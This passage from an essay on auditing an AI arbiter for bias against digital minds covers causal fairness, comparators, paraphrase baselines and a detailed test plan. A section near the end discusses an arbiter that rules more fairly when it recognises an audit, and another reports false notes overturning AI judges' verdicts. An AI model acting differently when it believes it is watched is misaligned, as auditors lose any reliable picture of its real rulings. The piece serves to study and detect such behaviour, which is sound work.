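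An auditor can test that assumption in steps, starting with the arbiter's real cases, then equalising the parties' resource needs, then adding a copy lock, and finally introducing the scanned human. If the arbiter's awards and reasons stay similar until the scanned human appears, and its whole approach then changes, I would put little weight on that last ruling. If its approach stays the same, the ruling is better evidence, though still weaker than a result for parties who could really exist. The auditor should report results for the scanned human separately from results for parties who could exist.

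### Why race may not be a detachable trait

Some critics of causal fairness raise a deeper objection, which would remain even if every combination of traits existed. They deny that one can, even in principle, change a social category while keeping everything else the same.

People often raise this as a practical problem. Nobody can change a driver's race at the moment when the police stop him, so some statisticians refuse to call race a cause at all. Kohler-Hausmann thinks researchers can get around the practical limits, but she objects because of what race is. She defends the constructivist view that racial categories consist of social meanings and practices that developed through slavery, segregation and other institutions. In her view, skin colour and names are only signs of the category. An experiment that changes these signs and claims to isolate "race" therefore treats race as a mere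 physical trait, like freckles.

Kohler-Hausmann illustrates this with a high school diploma. A researcher gives a black applicant and a white applicant the same diploma to make them equally qualified. But segregation and neglect have made the average quality of schools differ between black and white neighbourhoods, so an employer may read the same diploma differently depending on the applicant's race. The researcher could name a mostly white school, or an integrated one, or add a test score, but each choice brings its own assumptions. She concludes that there is no race-neutral way to present credentials in a racially stratified society.

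Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a similar argument against causal graphs. Direct and indirect effects make sense only if the graph is *modular*, meaning that an analyst can alter the mechanism behind one arrow without disturbing the others. In the Berkeley graph, the analyst must be able to change how sex influences the choice of department without changing what sex is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If women stopped facing different expectations about what to study, being a woman would no longer mean quite the same thing. They propose replacing causal graphs with diagrams of the features that constitute a category, so that people can debate which of those features make a practice unfair.

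This objection applies to path-specific methods too. A 2019 essay in Phenomenal World grants that they might seem, in theory, able to meet Kohler-Hausmann's challenge, since they count effects that pass through other attributes. But it points out that these methods still switch race between black and white at the top of a causal diagram.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise a further problem about what counterfactuals mean. On one influential theory, a counterfactual is true if its outcome holds in the imagined worlds most similar to ours. But similarity is vague, and different ways of ranking worlds can give contradictory answers. In the energy dispute, for example, what the digital mind would have received had it been biological depends on whether its needs also change in the most similar world. Kasirzadeh and Smart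 want researchers to state such choices openly, which is part of what a declaration does.

### Changing what the arbiter reads

An auditor can reply that she changes only what the arbiter reads about the claimant, so she never has to turn a digital mind into a human. Kohler-Hausmann discusses a similar proposal by the statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin, who study how a decision-maker responds to perceived race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this approach, which defines the effect of race as the effect of perceiving race, as the predominant view in causal inference research.

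The reply deals with the practical problem and a problem of timing. Everything that happened to a claimant before the hearing can stay fixed, because the change occurs only when the arbiter opens the docket. But Kohler-Hausmann argues that the reply does not answer her main objection. On her account, decision-makers interpret credentials in light of race, rather than perceiving them neutrally and then adding race, so two applicants with identical papers may still look different.

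Changing only the claimant's substrate in a docket can change how an arbiter weighs the same testimony. Suppose the claimant testifies to a fear of being switched off. An arbiter might believe a human who said this about her life-support machine, but suspect that a developer had trained a digital mind to say it. An auditor who attributes the resulting gap in rulings to substrate alone has missed a mediator, the credibility of the claimant's testimony.

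She could add that independent experts have confirmed the fear in both cases, which would show whether the gap came from doubt about the testimony. But someone has to notice that the sentence might mean different things, and decide whether the arbiter's doubt was reasonable. Kohler-Hausmann says much the same about audit studies. She calls them important and valuable, and accepts that they can provide evidence of discrimination. But she thinks the evidence persuades us because we already believe that people with those credentials deserve equal treatment, not because the experiment isolated race.

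### A more modest use of the counterfactual

A defender of counterfactual tests can accept much of this by treating a difference in outcome as necessary but not sufficient for discrimination. Suppose an arbiter settles every dispute by tossing a fair coin, and humans win seven of the first ten. No digital mind would have had a better chance as a human, so the arbiter has not discriminated, despite the uneven record. If the coin favours humans, the arbiter can no longer use this defence, but showing that a given difference is wrong would still require a moral argument.

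This version also limits how much has to change. The auditor keeps society as it is, with all its meanings and institutions, and considers how someone in the other group would have fared in it. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether that person would be the same individual, or assume they would be identical in every other way, since facts that depend on group membership may change with it.

Kohler-Hausmann agrees that a counterfactual difference does not by itself establish discrimination. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy, who is black, goes out in white make-up and gets a free newspaper that he would otherwise have had to pay for. She says that what we know about being black or white in America makes this discrimination rather than a shopkeeper's random whim.

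The remaining disagreement is partly about scope. Suppose that people in some society can buy and sell digital minds, and an arbiter gives these minds less energy because owned beings have no savings to protect. Comparing a digital mind with a human in the same society would reveal the lower award, but not how either would have fared if nobody could own a mind. A defender of the modest test can accept this limit and say that the injustice of ownership is real but belongs to the society as a whole. That seems right for an audit, which examines one arbiter's rulings, but it would be a poor reason to stop worrying about ownership.

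### Is substrate easier to vary than race?

Substrate is in some ways easier to change in isolation than race or sex. Whether a mind runs on neurons or computer chips is a physical fact, and one can describe it without referring to a history of slavery or segregation. If brain emulation works, the same psychology could exist in both forms. Digital minds also have few established social roles, so the word "digital" probably carries less accumulated meaning than "black" or "female".

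Yet the link between substrate and copyability may be partly a matter of definition. If a digital mind is one whose state a computer stores as exact symbols, then it is copyable in principle because it is digital. Drawing a causal arrow from substrate to copyability would then confuse a definition with a cause, much as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue about sex. This is a good reason to define copyability by what engineers can actually do now, which a copy lock can change without making the mind less digital.

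Overlap is much worse for substrate than for race. A black applicant and a white applicant can hold the same diploma, even if an employer interprets it differently, but a human and a typical digital mind cannot be equally copyable. Shulman and Bostrom also expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. An emulation's biological counterpart is fairly clear, but the counterpart of an AI that holds a thousand conversations at once is much less clear.

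So race is harder to vary because of what it means, while the difficulty with substrate is that the necessary combinations of facts are missing. Meaning could become more of a problem for substrate too. If digital minds become a recognised class of workers or property, an arbiter may start to interpret every line of their dockets with that status in mind. An arbiter that decides most disputes in a society could contribute to this, since a small discount on every digital claimant would make them poorer as a group.

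### Two kinds of comparator

In discrimination law, a comparator is the real or hypothetical person with whom a complainant compares her treatment. *Mutatis Mutandis* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) distinguishes two kinds. A *ceteris paribus* comparator differs from the complainant only in the protected attribute, while a *mutatis mutandis* comparator also differs in whatever that attribute has influenced.

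In Alvarez and Ruggieri's example, a university refuses tenure to Clara, who has published 12 papers. Mike also has 12 papers and did not get tenure either, so her claim fails if she is compared with him. But Clara is a mother, and research has found that parenthood reduces women's academic output more than men's. If she would have published 18 papers without that burden, her comparator is Vincent, who has 18 and got tenure. Alvarez and Ruggieri do not say that Vincent is the better comparator. They offer the adjusted comparator as a response to Kohler-Hausmann, but reject her hostility to causal models.

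They show how much the choice matters with data on 21,790 law school applicants and a simulated admissions rule that uses only grades and test scores. For each non-white applicant, one method finds the most similar non-white applicants and the white applicants with the most similar scores, then compares rejection rates. With 25 people in each group, it flags 40 cases of possible discrimination. The other method first estimates the scores the applicant would have had if white, then looks for white applicants with those scores, and it flags 296 cases. For sex, the corresponding figures are 117 and 106, so adjusting the scores does not always produce more cases.

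The admissions rule never uses race or sex, so an exact twin would always have received the same decision, and the 40 cases must come from imperfect matches. Most of the 296 presumably reflect the model's estimate of how race influences grades and test scores. An auditor who had declared grades and test scores as resolving variables would have no reason to fail the rule.

The path-specific audit combines the two kinds of comparator. It matches the parties on declared mediators and adjusts the undeclared ones. The arbiter in the earlier worked example awarded a typical digital mind 36 units. The comparator depends on the declaration:

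| Declared mediators | Biological comparator | Award | Digital mind's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary human with a need of 8 | 76 | 40 |
| Resource need | Human with a need of 2 | 64 | 28 |
| Resource need, copyability | Copyable human with a need of 2 | 49 | 13 |
| All three | Copyable, pausable human with a need of 2 | 44 | 8 |

In Clara's case, the exact match, Mike, is easy to find, while the fully adjusted comparator is Vincent, whose 18 papers depend on an estimate of how much motherhood reduced her output. The energy dispute is the reverse, because the fully adjusted comparator is an ordinary human and the exact match is someone no arbiter has ever met. An auditor who wants to isolate the eight units of plain favouritism has to rely on that imaginary person. She can make the result easier to judge by printing the comparator's description next to the shortfall, so that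 readers know whom the digital mind was supposed to resemble.

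## Measuring pathways in a language model that acts as arbiter

### What changes along with substrate

An auditor who replaces "human" with "digital mind" in a docket changes the wording and tone as well as the one fact she means to change. "Digital mind" is a much rarer phrase than "human", and it can make an ordinary dispute over energy read like science fiction. It may also lead a language model to assume things that aren't in the docket, such as that the claimant has an owner, thinks quickly or has no children. Another name for the same substrate could prompt other assumptions, since "AI program" suggests a product and "software person" suggests someone with a life story.

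Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call such an edit a compound treatment, because it bundles the variable of interest with the words that express it. Substrate has one well-defined effect on an award only if every way of expressing it has the same effect, an assumption that statisticians call *treatment variation irrelevance*. If an arbiter takes ten units from an "AI program" and two from a "software person", there is no single figure for what it takes from digital claimants. The auditor can report each name separately or average over a stated list of names. (This problem concerns the text, and it would remain even if nobody objected in principle to varying substrate by itself.)

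### Gender swaps and paraphrases

Yang and colleagues took 919 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, after removing those in which the patient's gender was clinically relevant. They swapped the gendered words in each question and counted how often a model changed its answer. For comparison, they also paraphrased one sentence of each original question, which changed about the same proportion of the text. A model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer 14.9% of the time after the gender swap and 14.1% of the time after the paraphrase, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.27). Without the paraphrases, the 14.9% would have looked like worrying sensitivity to gender.

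For a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7.4% for gender and 6.0% for paraphrasing, a gap that chance alone would produce about 4% of the time. The larger model was steadier overall, and its response to gender was easier to distinguish from its response to paraphrasing.

The same comparison changed the results of an earlier study, MedPerturb, which had reported that gender and writing style influenced models' medical advice more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues used its 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions about treatment. They tested four edits (swapping gender, removing gender, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language) on two models. They applied five statistical measures to each question, which made 120 tests in total. After they corrected for the number of tests, only five showed an effect significantly larger than that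 of paraphrasing. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model.

This method can still detect real effects. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, one model changed its answer 87% of the time and the other 96%. They also found gender bias when the models had to name the profession of each person in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. Making the subject of a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, enough to turn an even chance into a 38% chance.

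The models were usually so confident that this shift rarely changed their answers. In the larger model, swapping gender changed answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. An arbiter with a similar bias against digital minds might show it only when the two claims are nearly balanced, so an audit needs many close cases.

### Size and direction

In another reanalysis, Yang and colleagues used 70 scenarios from DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people. They compared a white, 60-year-old man with people who differed from him in gender, race or age. In the larger model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" by one unit on average, enough to turn an even chance into 73%. But none of the 14 comparisons showed an effect significantly larger than that of a matched paraphrase.

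It would be a mistake to conclude that the model had no racial lean. These tests compared the sizes of the changes and ignored their direction. Suppose an auditor submits 100 yes-or-no dockets. Making the claimant digital changes 14 rulings, and paraphrasing also changes 14:

| Edit | Yes becomes no | No becomes yes | Rulings changed | Net effect on claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant becomes digital | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 fewer awards |
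| Paraphrase | 7 | 7 | 14 | None |

An auditor who compared the totals would find no bias in this arbiter, although digital claimants lose 14 awards and gain none. Yang and colleagues recommend that investigators with a directional hypothesis use a regression that estimates direction, as they did with the biographies. An audit of awards should put direction first, because a digital mind's complaint is that it received less, not that its award was unstable.

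The size of the changes is still worth measuring, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out and because their size shows how erratic the arbiter is. If harmless rewording moves a typical award by 15 units, neither party should trust the arbiter, whatever the audit finds about substrate.

### A paraphrase baseline for dockets

The paraphrase baseline is the change in rulings that harmless rewording causes. To measure it, the auditor rewords each docket without altering any fact that could matter, submits both versions, and compares the awards. Deciding which rewordings are harmless is difficult. "The claimant needs two units" and "the claimant requests two units" differ by one word, but the second leaves room to doubt the need. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a medical case can shift its emphasis. Such a shift inflates the baseline and makes real bias harder to detect,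 so someone who has not seen the awards should check every paraphrase against a list of the docket's facts.

A paraphrase should also change as much text as the edit it is compared with. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of text that a paraphrase changed from 5% to 60%, one model's rate of changed answers on a question about home care rose from 6% to 14%. They also tried a simpler baseline that adds one fixed, irrelevant sentence to every prompt. Edits to writing style seemed to have many more significant effects when compared with this baseline, probably because they changed far more text.

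Matching is easier when the edit is small. When the edit changed at most 5% of the text, 153 of 157 paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target, compared with only 43 of 196 when it changed more than 20%. An auditor can keep her edits small by listing the claimant's substrate, copyability and pausability as short entries near the top of the docket instead of scattering them through the story.

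She also needs to submit each version several times, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) argues that running the model again on an altered prompt is enough to find out how it would have answered that prompt. Each run gives one answer the model might have produced, and many runs show how likely each answer is. This works without access to the model's internals. Some other researchers have argued that it also requires control over the random process, which the makers of commercial models do not give. Changing a setting such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, effectively creates a different model, so the audit should use the settings the arbiter uses in real cases.

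Repeated runs cannot replace the paraphrase baseline. In the MedPerturb reanalysis, edits changed the answers by more than random variation would explain in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Twelve of those 14 showed no significant effect when compared with paraphrasing. The two tests used different statistics, as Yang and colleagues point out, so the difference in baseline may not account for all twelve.

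Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, likewise measure a judge's variation between runs separately from its sensitivity to formatting. They then add random noise to the judge's scores so that, with high probability, the measured bias changes them by less than a chosen amount. Adding noise would be a poor remedy for bias in rulings that award the energy someone needs to stay alive. The guarantee also covers only a fixed set of cases and biases no larger than those measured, and an auditor should state this limit in her report.

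An award of energy has an advantage over a yes-or-no answer because it can show a change too small to reverse a ruling. Yang and colleagues get similar detail from the probabilities that a model assigns to each answer, but commercial models often don't provide these. The average signed difference between awards should be the main measure, supported by the average absolute difference and the spread.

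### When a stated fact may not take effect

A paraphrase baseline does not control for the traits that a model infers from substrate. Even stating those traits in the docket may not be enough. Ren and colleagues found that telling a model that a person has no preference often fails to stop an unrelated choice from shifting with that person's attitude to risk or time, although stating a definite preference nearly always works. They counted a shift when the probability of the choice moved by more than 15 percentage points. When they told the model that the person had no preference, the choice still shifted in 37.7% to 76.3% of 477 artificial decision problems, depending on the model.

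The models had read the prompt correctly. On a second set of 160 questions, Ren and colleagues also asked five models what the prompt said about the person's preference. In 515 of 800 tests, the model correctly answered at least 90% of the time that the prompt stated no preference, but its choice still shifted with the person's attitude to risk or time.

They then tested how this could distort an experiment. The models chose between a volatile and a stable investment fund for people described as either risk-seeking or cautious. The prompt stated that the person had no colour preference and that the funds' brochure colours were random. When the volatile fund had a vivid brochure, the models were 95 percentage points more likely to choose it for risk-seeking people than for cautious ones. When it had a muted brochure, the difference was 69.5 points. The irrelevant brochure colour changed the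 measured effect of risk attitude by 25.5 points on average, although it made almost no difference in two of the five models.

If a docket states "Engineers cannot copy this mind", the arbiter might repeat this correctly and still give the mind the award it would give a claimant that can be copied. The evidence for this is indirect, since it comes from models that were imitating people. The sentence about copying is also definite, so it might work as well as the definite preferences did.

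There is reason to doubt that it would. Ren and colleagues examined the models' internal calculations and found that a definite preference pushed the choice strongly towards one option, which left little room for other influences. "Engineers cannot copy this mind" does not name an award in the way that "The user prefers muted colours" names the answer to a question about colour, and in that respect it is more like a statement of no preference.

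Asking the arbiter whether the claimant can be copied would catch a misreading, but it would not show that the answer affected the award. A better check is to change whether the docket describes the claimant as copyable and compare the awards. Suppose a human who can be copied receives 15 units less than one who cannot, while a digital mind receives the same low award under either description. The most likely explanation is that the arbiter treats every digital mind as copyable.

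An auditor who had declared copyability would count that loss as an unresolved effect, because the docket's statement about copying was the same for both parties. This is right, since the digital mind would lose energy over a property it doesn't have. The auditor should also describe the cause, since an arbiter that ignores a stated fact may need a different repair from one that disfavours digital minds as such.

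Telling the arbiter to disregard substrate may not help much. Ren and colleagues tried telling models what a described trait should affect and forbidding them to use it elsewhere, but none of these instructions consistently removed the unwanted shifts. They also blocked the internal connections through which the models read the description of the person while comparing options. This reduced the shifts by 72% to 88%, but also removed most of the influence the description was supposed to have.

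### Paths into and around a concept

Ren and colleagues interpret their experiment in terms of paths, in a way that resembles the docket test. A description of someone as risk-seeking may influence an investment through the concept of risk preference, which is an admissible path. It should not influence the choice of wallpaper, because any path to that choice runs outside the concept. If they are right that no admissible path to the wallpaper exists, the description's total effect on that choice equals its effect along forbidden paths. They can measure this total effect by changing the description, without separating the paths.

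An auditor could use the same idea by writing disputes in which copyability, pausability and resource need have no bearing. Suppose a power company double-charged a human and a digital mind, and each wants twelve credits back. If the arbiter refunds twelve to the human and ten to the digital mind, none of the three mediators could justify the difference, so the auditor would not need to declare any of them. But she has to be right that there is no good reason for the difference. For example, if the digital mind's owner had paid part of the bill, some of the refund might properly go to the owner.

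These simple disputes would show whether the arbiter treats digital minds worse when nothing else is at issue, but not how it weighs need against scarcity. They can therefore only supplement dockets like the one in the energy dispute.

Ren and colleagues describe their results as proxies for the forbidden effect and do not claim to have identified a natural path-specific effect, for two reasons. First, the mediators in their experiments are concepts inside a language model, and nobody can observe those concepts directly. Second, a natural path-specific effect depends on nested counterfactuals, like the mixed case Y_b(C(b), P(b), R(d)) in the energy dispute, and the experiments could not test the assumptions needed to calculate these outcomes.

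The docket test has the same limit. The auditor can report how awards change with the stated substrate when the other stated facts stay the same. But she cannot claim to have held fixed what the arbiter infers about the claimant's copyability, because she controls only what the text states about it.

### Evidence from custody, treasure and reviewers' notes

The closest existing study to a ruling between two parties is *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026), which gave four models a divorce case under Czech law and asked how the parents should share the care of their children. One version named the parents Adam and Eve, and the other called them Parent1 and Parent2. Each case gave one parent one of nine problems, such as depression, heavy drinking or violence. The researchers submitted every combination 20 times.

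In cases of violence against the other parent, GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, gave a violent Adam 1.9% of the care on average and a violent Eve 22.2%. With neutral labels, the gap reversed, and the parent in Adam's position received 14.7% while the one in Eve's position received 5.3%. For depression, Adam and Eve received almost the same share, at 47.5% and 48.8%.

The violence figures rest on at most 20 answers each, and the answers about Eve varied so much that a few unusual ones could account for much of the gap. Harašta and colleagues call their results exploratory and do not claim a causal effect. They used no paraphrase baseline, and they always described Adam or Parent1 first. Parent2 had also taken parental leave and earned less, either of which might have suggested that Parent2 was a woman. As in the energy dispute, a model divides something valuable between two parties, but the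 study does not show how a model would treat substrate.

An auditor could still borrow the neutral version. If "Claimant 1" and "Claimant 2" each get 50 units, and the split changes to 58 and 42 when their substrates are named, then naming the substrates has shifted eight units. She would have to remove clues to substrate, such as insulin and server time, from the neutral version, so it would suit only simple disputes. She should also count unusable answers, which made up 9% to 20% of responses in the custody study, depending on the model. If an arbiter fails to give a usable award more often when the claimant is digital, excluding those cases could hide a bias.

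Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, studied the division of resources with the model as one of the recipients. They told each model that it was one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure, gave it a share, and asked whether the share was acceptable or whether it wanted to swap. They compared the answers with those of 150 people given the same questions. The models agreed with their human counterparts 55% to 67% of the time, and the larger reasoning models were no closer to humans than some smaller ones. Unlike the humans, the models almost never accepted a swap that would leave them worse off but help someone else.

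This is further from a ruling on entitlements, because a model that judges its own share is not an impartial arbiter. Han and colleagues also left out need-based fairness, although need is central to the energy dispute, and none of their questions set a human against an AI. Their most useful finding for an auditor is that the form of the question mattered. In three models whose written reasoning they examined, asking about a swap led to reasoning about personal gain, while asking whether a share was acceptable led to reasoning about fair shares or envy. An audit should therefore ask for awards in exactly the form the arbiter uses in practice.

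Some evidence also suggests that models give less weight to a statement when it comes from an AI. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges that could run code and inspect files to decide whether another AI system had completed a task. A false note stating that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. A separate experiment with one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, varied the note's supposed source. The note had the largest effect when it was attributed to a domain expert and the smallest, though still substantial, when it was attributed to an earlier AI judge.

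The label in this experiment described a reviewer rather than a party with a stake in the outcome. A domain expert also differs from an AI judge in expertise as well as substrate, so the experiment cannot show that substrate caused the difference. The result does make it more plausible that an arbiter would discount a digital mind's own testimony. The auditor can test for this by comparing rulings in cases where both parties agree on the facts with rulings in cases where every fact comes from the claimant.

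### A test plan

The plan below tests an arbiter that may award a claimant up to 100 units from a reserve. Resource need is the only declared mediator, so the biological partner is an ordinary human whom nobody can copy or pause. The same procedure would work for other declarations, with different partner dockets.

| Feature of the docket | Versions |
|---|---|
| Claimant's substrate | Digital or biological |
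| Copyability and pausability | Both present if digital, both absent if biological |
| Resource need | 2 or 8, the same for both partners |
| Order of the parties | Claimant named first or second |
| Wording | Original and two paraphrases |
| Name for a digital claimant | "Digital mind", "AI program" or "software person", each used in a third of the stories |

The auditor starts with 200 different stories, at least half of them close cases. Each story has four settings, which combine two levels of need with two orders. In each setting, she submits both substrates in three wordings, five times each, for 30 submissions. That makes 120 submissions per story and 24,000 for the audit. This number is large but not unusual, as Ren and colleagues ran 16,120 evaluations per model for their investment experiment.

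Writing more stories improves precision more than submitting the same ones more often. Suppose the gap between a digital claimant's award and its partner's has a standard deviation of seven units across stories, and a single award has a standard deviation of ten across runs. With 15 runs per substrate in each setting, the standard error of the average gap across 200 stories is about 0.56 units. Ten times as many runs would reduce it only to 0.50, while ten times as many stories would reduce it to 0.18. These standard deviations are guesses, so the auditor should replace them with figures from a pilot of about 20 stories.

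Yes-or-no rulings carry less information than numerical awards. Ren and colleagues simulated choosing between two conditions with 100 answers each, at rates near 50%. When the true difference was three percentage points, the wrong condition came out ahead about a third of the time. They calculate that an investigator could need 8,537 answers in each condition to establish that two rates differ by no more than about 1.5 points.

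Before the main run, the auditor tests the audit. For a small set of stories, she instructs the arbiter to give digital claimants ten units less than it otherwise would, and checks that the measured gap grows by about ten. She then changes only the filing date, by one day, and checks that the awards stay about the same. Yang and colleagues used a similar pair of checks. They changed either a patient's gender or the patient's age (by one year), then asked about the patient's gender.

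She also fixes the decision rule in advance:

1. **Set a tolerance.** In this example it is three units in either direction.
2. **Estimate the signed gap.** For each setting, she averages the difference between the digital and biological awards over all 200 stories and calculates a confidence interval. Because there are four settings, she uses a 98.75% interval, which would extend about 1.4 units either side of the estimate.
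3. **Reach a verdict.** The arbiter fails if the whole interval lies beyond the tolerance in any setting, and passes this part if the interval lies within the tolerance in every setting. Any other result is undecided, and she needs more stories.
4. **Compare with the paraphrase baseline.** She calculates how far awards move, in either direction, when only the wording changes and when only the substrate edit is made. If the substrate edit moves them significantly further, the arbiter does not pass, even if the gaps average out to zero.
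5. **Report instability.** If rewording alone moves the average award by more than five units, she reports the arbiter as unreliable, whatever the other results.

With these figures, an arbiter that took eight units from every digital claimant would almost certainly fail. One that took four would usually get an undecided result, because its interval would run from about 2.6 to 5.4, which includes the tolerance of three. The tolerance is a judgement about how much unfairness matters, and three units may be far too many if losing them would determine whether someone survives.

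She should also publish the results separately for each name used for the digital claimant. If the arbiter gives less weight to the claimant only when it is called an "AI program", the average over all three names would understate the effect on claimants with that label.

### If the arbiter recognises the test

An arbiter might rule more carefully if it recognises an audit. Matched dockets that differ only in substrate are an obvious sign of one, so the auditor should submit each docket in a separate session, formatted like a real case and mixed with ordinary work. These steps make the arbiter less likely to recognise the audit, but they don't show whether recognising it would change its rulings.

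To find out, she can run a further experiment that adds one line to each docket. One version says that the award takes effect today, another that the file is part of a bias audit, and a third that the clerk received the file on a Tuesday. The third controls for the effect of adding any line. If the average gap between digital and biological claimants is eight units with the clerk's line and one unit with the audit notice, the arbiter is fairer when told about the audit. Using the earlier figures and 200 stories in one setting, she could estimate the difference between two such gaps to within about 1.6 units.

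If the three gaps are similar, being tested may not affect the arbiter's rulings, or the arbiter may have recognised all three versions as tests. Asking a fresh session of the same model how likely each file is to be artificial would help distinguish these explanations. The auditor could then check whether the gap is larger in the dockets that the model rates as most convincing. She should make this comparison within each type of story, because the most convincing dockets may also involve the most ordinary disputes.

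Once digital claimants come before the arbiter, the auditor can run a harder test with real cases. She can take finished cases, remove the names, and resubmit each file with its facts unchanged. If digital claimants regularly do better on resubmission than in the original rulings, while humans do not, the arbiter may be treating audits differently from real cases. She would first have to rule out a change in the model, or in the information available to it, between the two rulings.

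## Whether the auditor can stay neutral about which pathways are legitimate

Even if an arbiter rules on test dockets the same way it rules on real ones, the audit's result depends on which mediators the auditor has declared, and people disagree about what to declare. The auditor could try to stay out of that dispute by reporting what follows from each possible declaration and letting someone else choose. She would then report that if copyability and resource need may count, the arbiter gave this digital mind 13 units too few. Someone who thinks copyability should never count could still accept that statement as true.

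Many researchers on causal fairness stay neutral about which pathways are legitimate. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) defends no particular set of forbidden pathways and says its method can handle any set whose effects can be calculated from the data. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) leaves the choice to ethical standards and the context. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of fairness definitions, describes the unfair pathways as "user-specified" and adds that causal language can make value judgements more explicit. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) propose that engineers develop ways to detect bias, while lawyers, social scientists and policymakers supply the norms.

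### One arbiter under eight declarations

The arbiter in the earlier worked example awarded a digital mind 36 units. Three mediators allow eight declarations, each with its own biological partner:

| Declared mediators | Biological partner's award | Unresolved effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | −40 |
| Copyability | 61 | −25 |
| Pausability | 71 | −35 |
| Resource need | 64 | −28 |
| Copyability and pausability | 56 | −20 |
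| Copyability and resource need | 49 | −13 |
| Pausability and resource need | 59 | −23 |
| All three | 44 | −8 |

The auditor needs only nine dockets per story to fill in this table, one for the digital mind and one for each partner. Readers can find the row that matches their own views and see how much their disagreements matter. A disagreement only about pausability amounts to five units, while one only about copyability amounts to 15.

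Eight units remain whichever pathways are declared legitimate, because they don't pass through any of the three mediators. A reader therefore doesn't need to decide whether copyability, pausability or resource need should count to conclude that the arbiter disfavours digital minds.

The auditor does have to believe that substrate itself should not count. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention an admissions committee that considers race directly, under an affirmative action policy, but tries to block the influence that race has through culturally biased tests. A settlement trying to protect a shrinking human minority might defend a direct preference for humans in a similar way. Only someone who permitted that preference, along with all three mediators, would find no shortfall.

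The rows also agree partly by luck. If the arbiter added eight units to every digital claimant's award instead of subtracting them, the unresolved effect would be −24 with nothing declared and +8 with everything declared. The auditor would find a bias against digital minds in the first case and against humans in the second. Each finding would be correct given its declaration, but no verdict would hold under every declaration.

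The evidence is better for some rows than for others. Six of the eight partners are humans whom engineers can copy or pause, and no such humans exist. The last row requires the least moral choice, but its partner is the strangest. The auditor can check that row by comparing an ordinary human with a digital mind that nobody can copy or pause, both with a need of 2. This arbiter would award the human 64 units and the digital mind 56, which gives −8 again. The check would miss an arbiter that penalises copyability only in digital minds.

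### Choosing the variables

The table has eight rows because the auditor treated copyability, pausability and resource need as separate variables. She could have merged copyability and pausability into one variable, whether a saved state exists. The table would then have four rows, with effects of −40, −20, −28 and −8, but none would fit the view of a reader who accepts pausability and rejects copyability. Adding variables would make the table unwieldy, since ten would produce 1,024 rows.

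Leaving a variable out is also a choice. Suppose five of the last eight units come from the arbiter's doubts about the digital mind's testimony. A reader who considers those doubts reasonable would want a row that subtracted the five units and showed −3. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a system that automatically fines every driver who exceeds the speed limit. The system is impartial, but it doesn't account for one driver who was rushing to visit a sick relative in hospital. The chapter also cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that the rule of treating like cases alike needs a further standard for deciding which cases are alike. An auditor who lists the variables supplies part of that standard.

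Her list of case facts matters as much as her list of mediators. She keeps the case facts the same in both dockets, so the audit doesn't treat their influence as unfair. Suppose the arbiter favours long-standing residents, and digital minds began arriving in the settlement only last year. If the auditor lists length of residence as a case fact, the resulting disadvantage won't appear in the table. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* identifies a similar gap in causal definitions of fairness. These definitions cover only the effects of the sensitive attribute, so they permit disparities that arise because something else influences both the attribute and the decision. Researchers who study health disparities do count these.

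None of this lets the auditor steer the result as she likes, because a critic can ask her to split a variable or add one, and she can write more dockets. She could also adopt a rule for choosing variables, such as giving a separate entry to every fact that either party, or the arbiter in its written reasons, offers as a ground for the award. The variables would then come from the dispute and not from her own views. (The rule does favour parties who argue well. A claimant without a lawyer may not know which facts to raise.)

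The number of rows is a smaller problem. The auditor doesn't have to judge the legitimacy of every pathway separately, which Kilbertus and colleagues call tedious. The effects here add up, so she can publish the four contributions of −15, −5, −12 and −8, and readers can work out any row themselves. If the effects interact, she will have to publish the rows that people want to defend.

### Pathways that nobody has declared

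Every row adopts the sceptic viewpoint described earlier. If nobody had labelled any mediator yet, a sceptic would report a shortfall of 40 units. An auditor with the benevolent viewpoint, who objects only to proxies, would report no shortfall from the same awards.

Publishing all eight rows removes most of this difference, because each mediator counts as acceptable in half of them. The default still determines how influences that nobody listed are treated, and these all fall in the last eight units, along with any plain favouritism. A careful auditor would describe those units as unexplained and say which explanations she has ruled out. Whether the arbiter's defenders must then justify those units, or its critics must prove them unfair, is a moral question about who should bear the risk of a mistake.

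*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) compares two similar positions. The first is that an algorithm is unfair if it relies on a morally objectionable causal path. The second is that any path from a protected characteristic to the decision creates at least a provisional claim of unfairness. The paper finds difficulties with both, but it objects to the first for permitting too much. If hiring became fair, the path from race to income would no longer be objectionable, but it would be odd to conclude that a court could then base its trial decisions on income.

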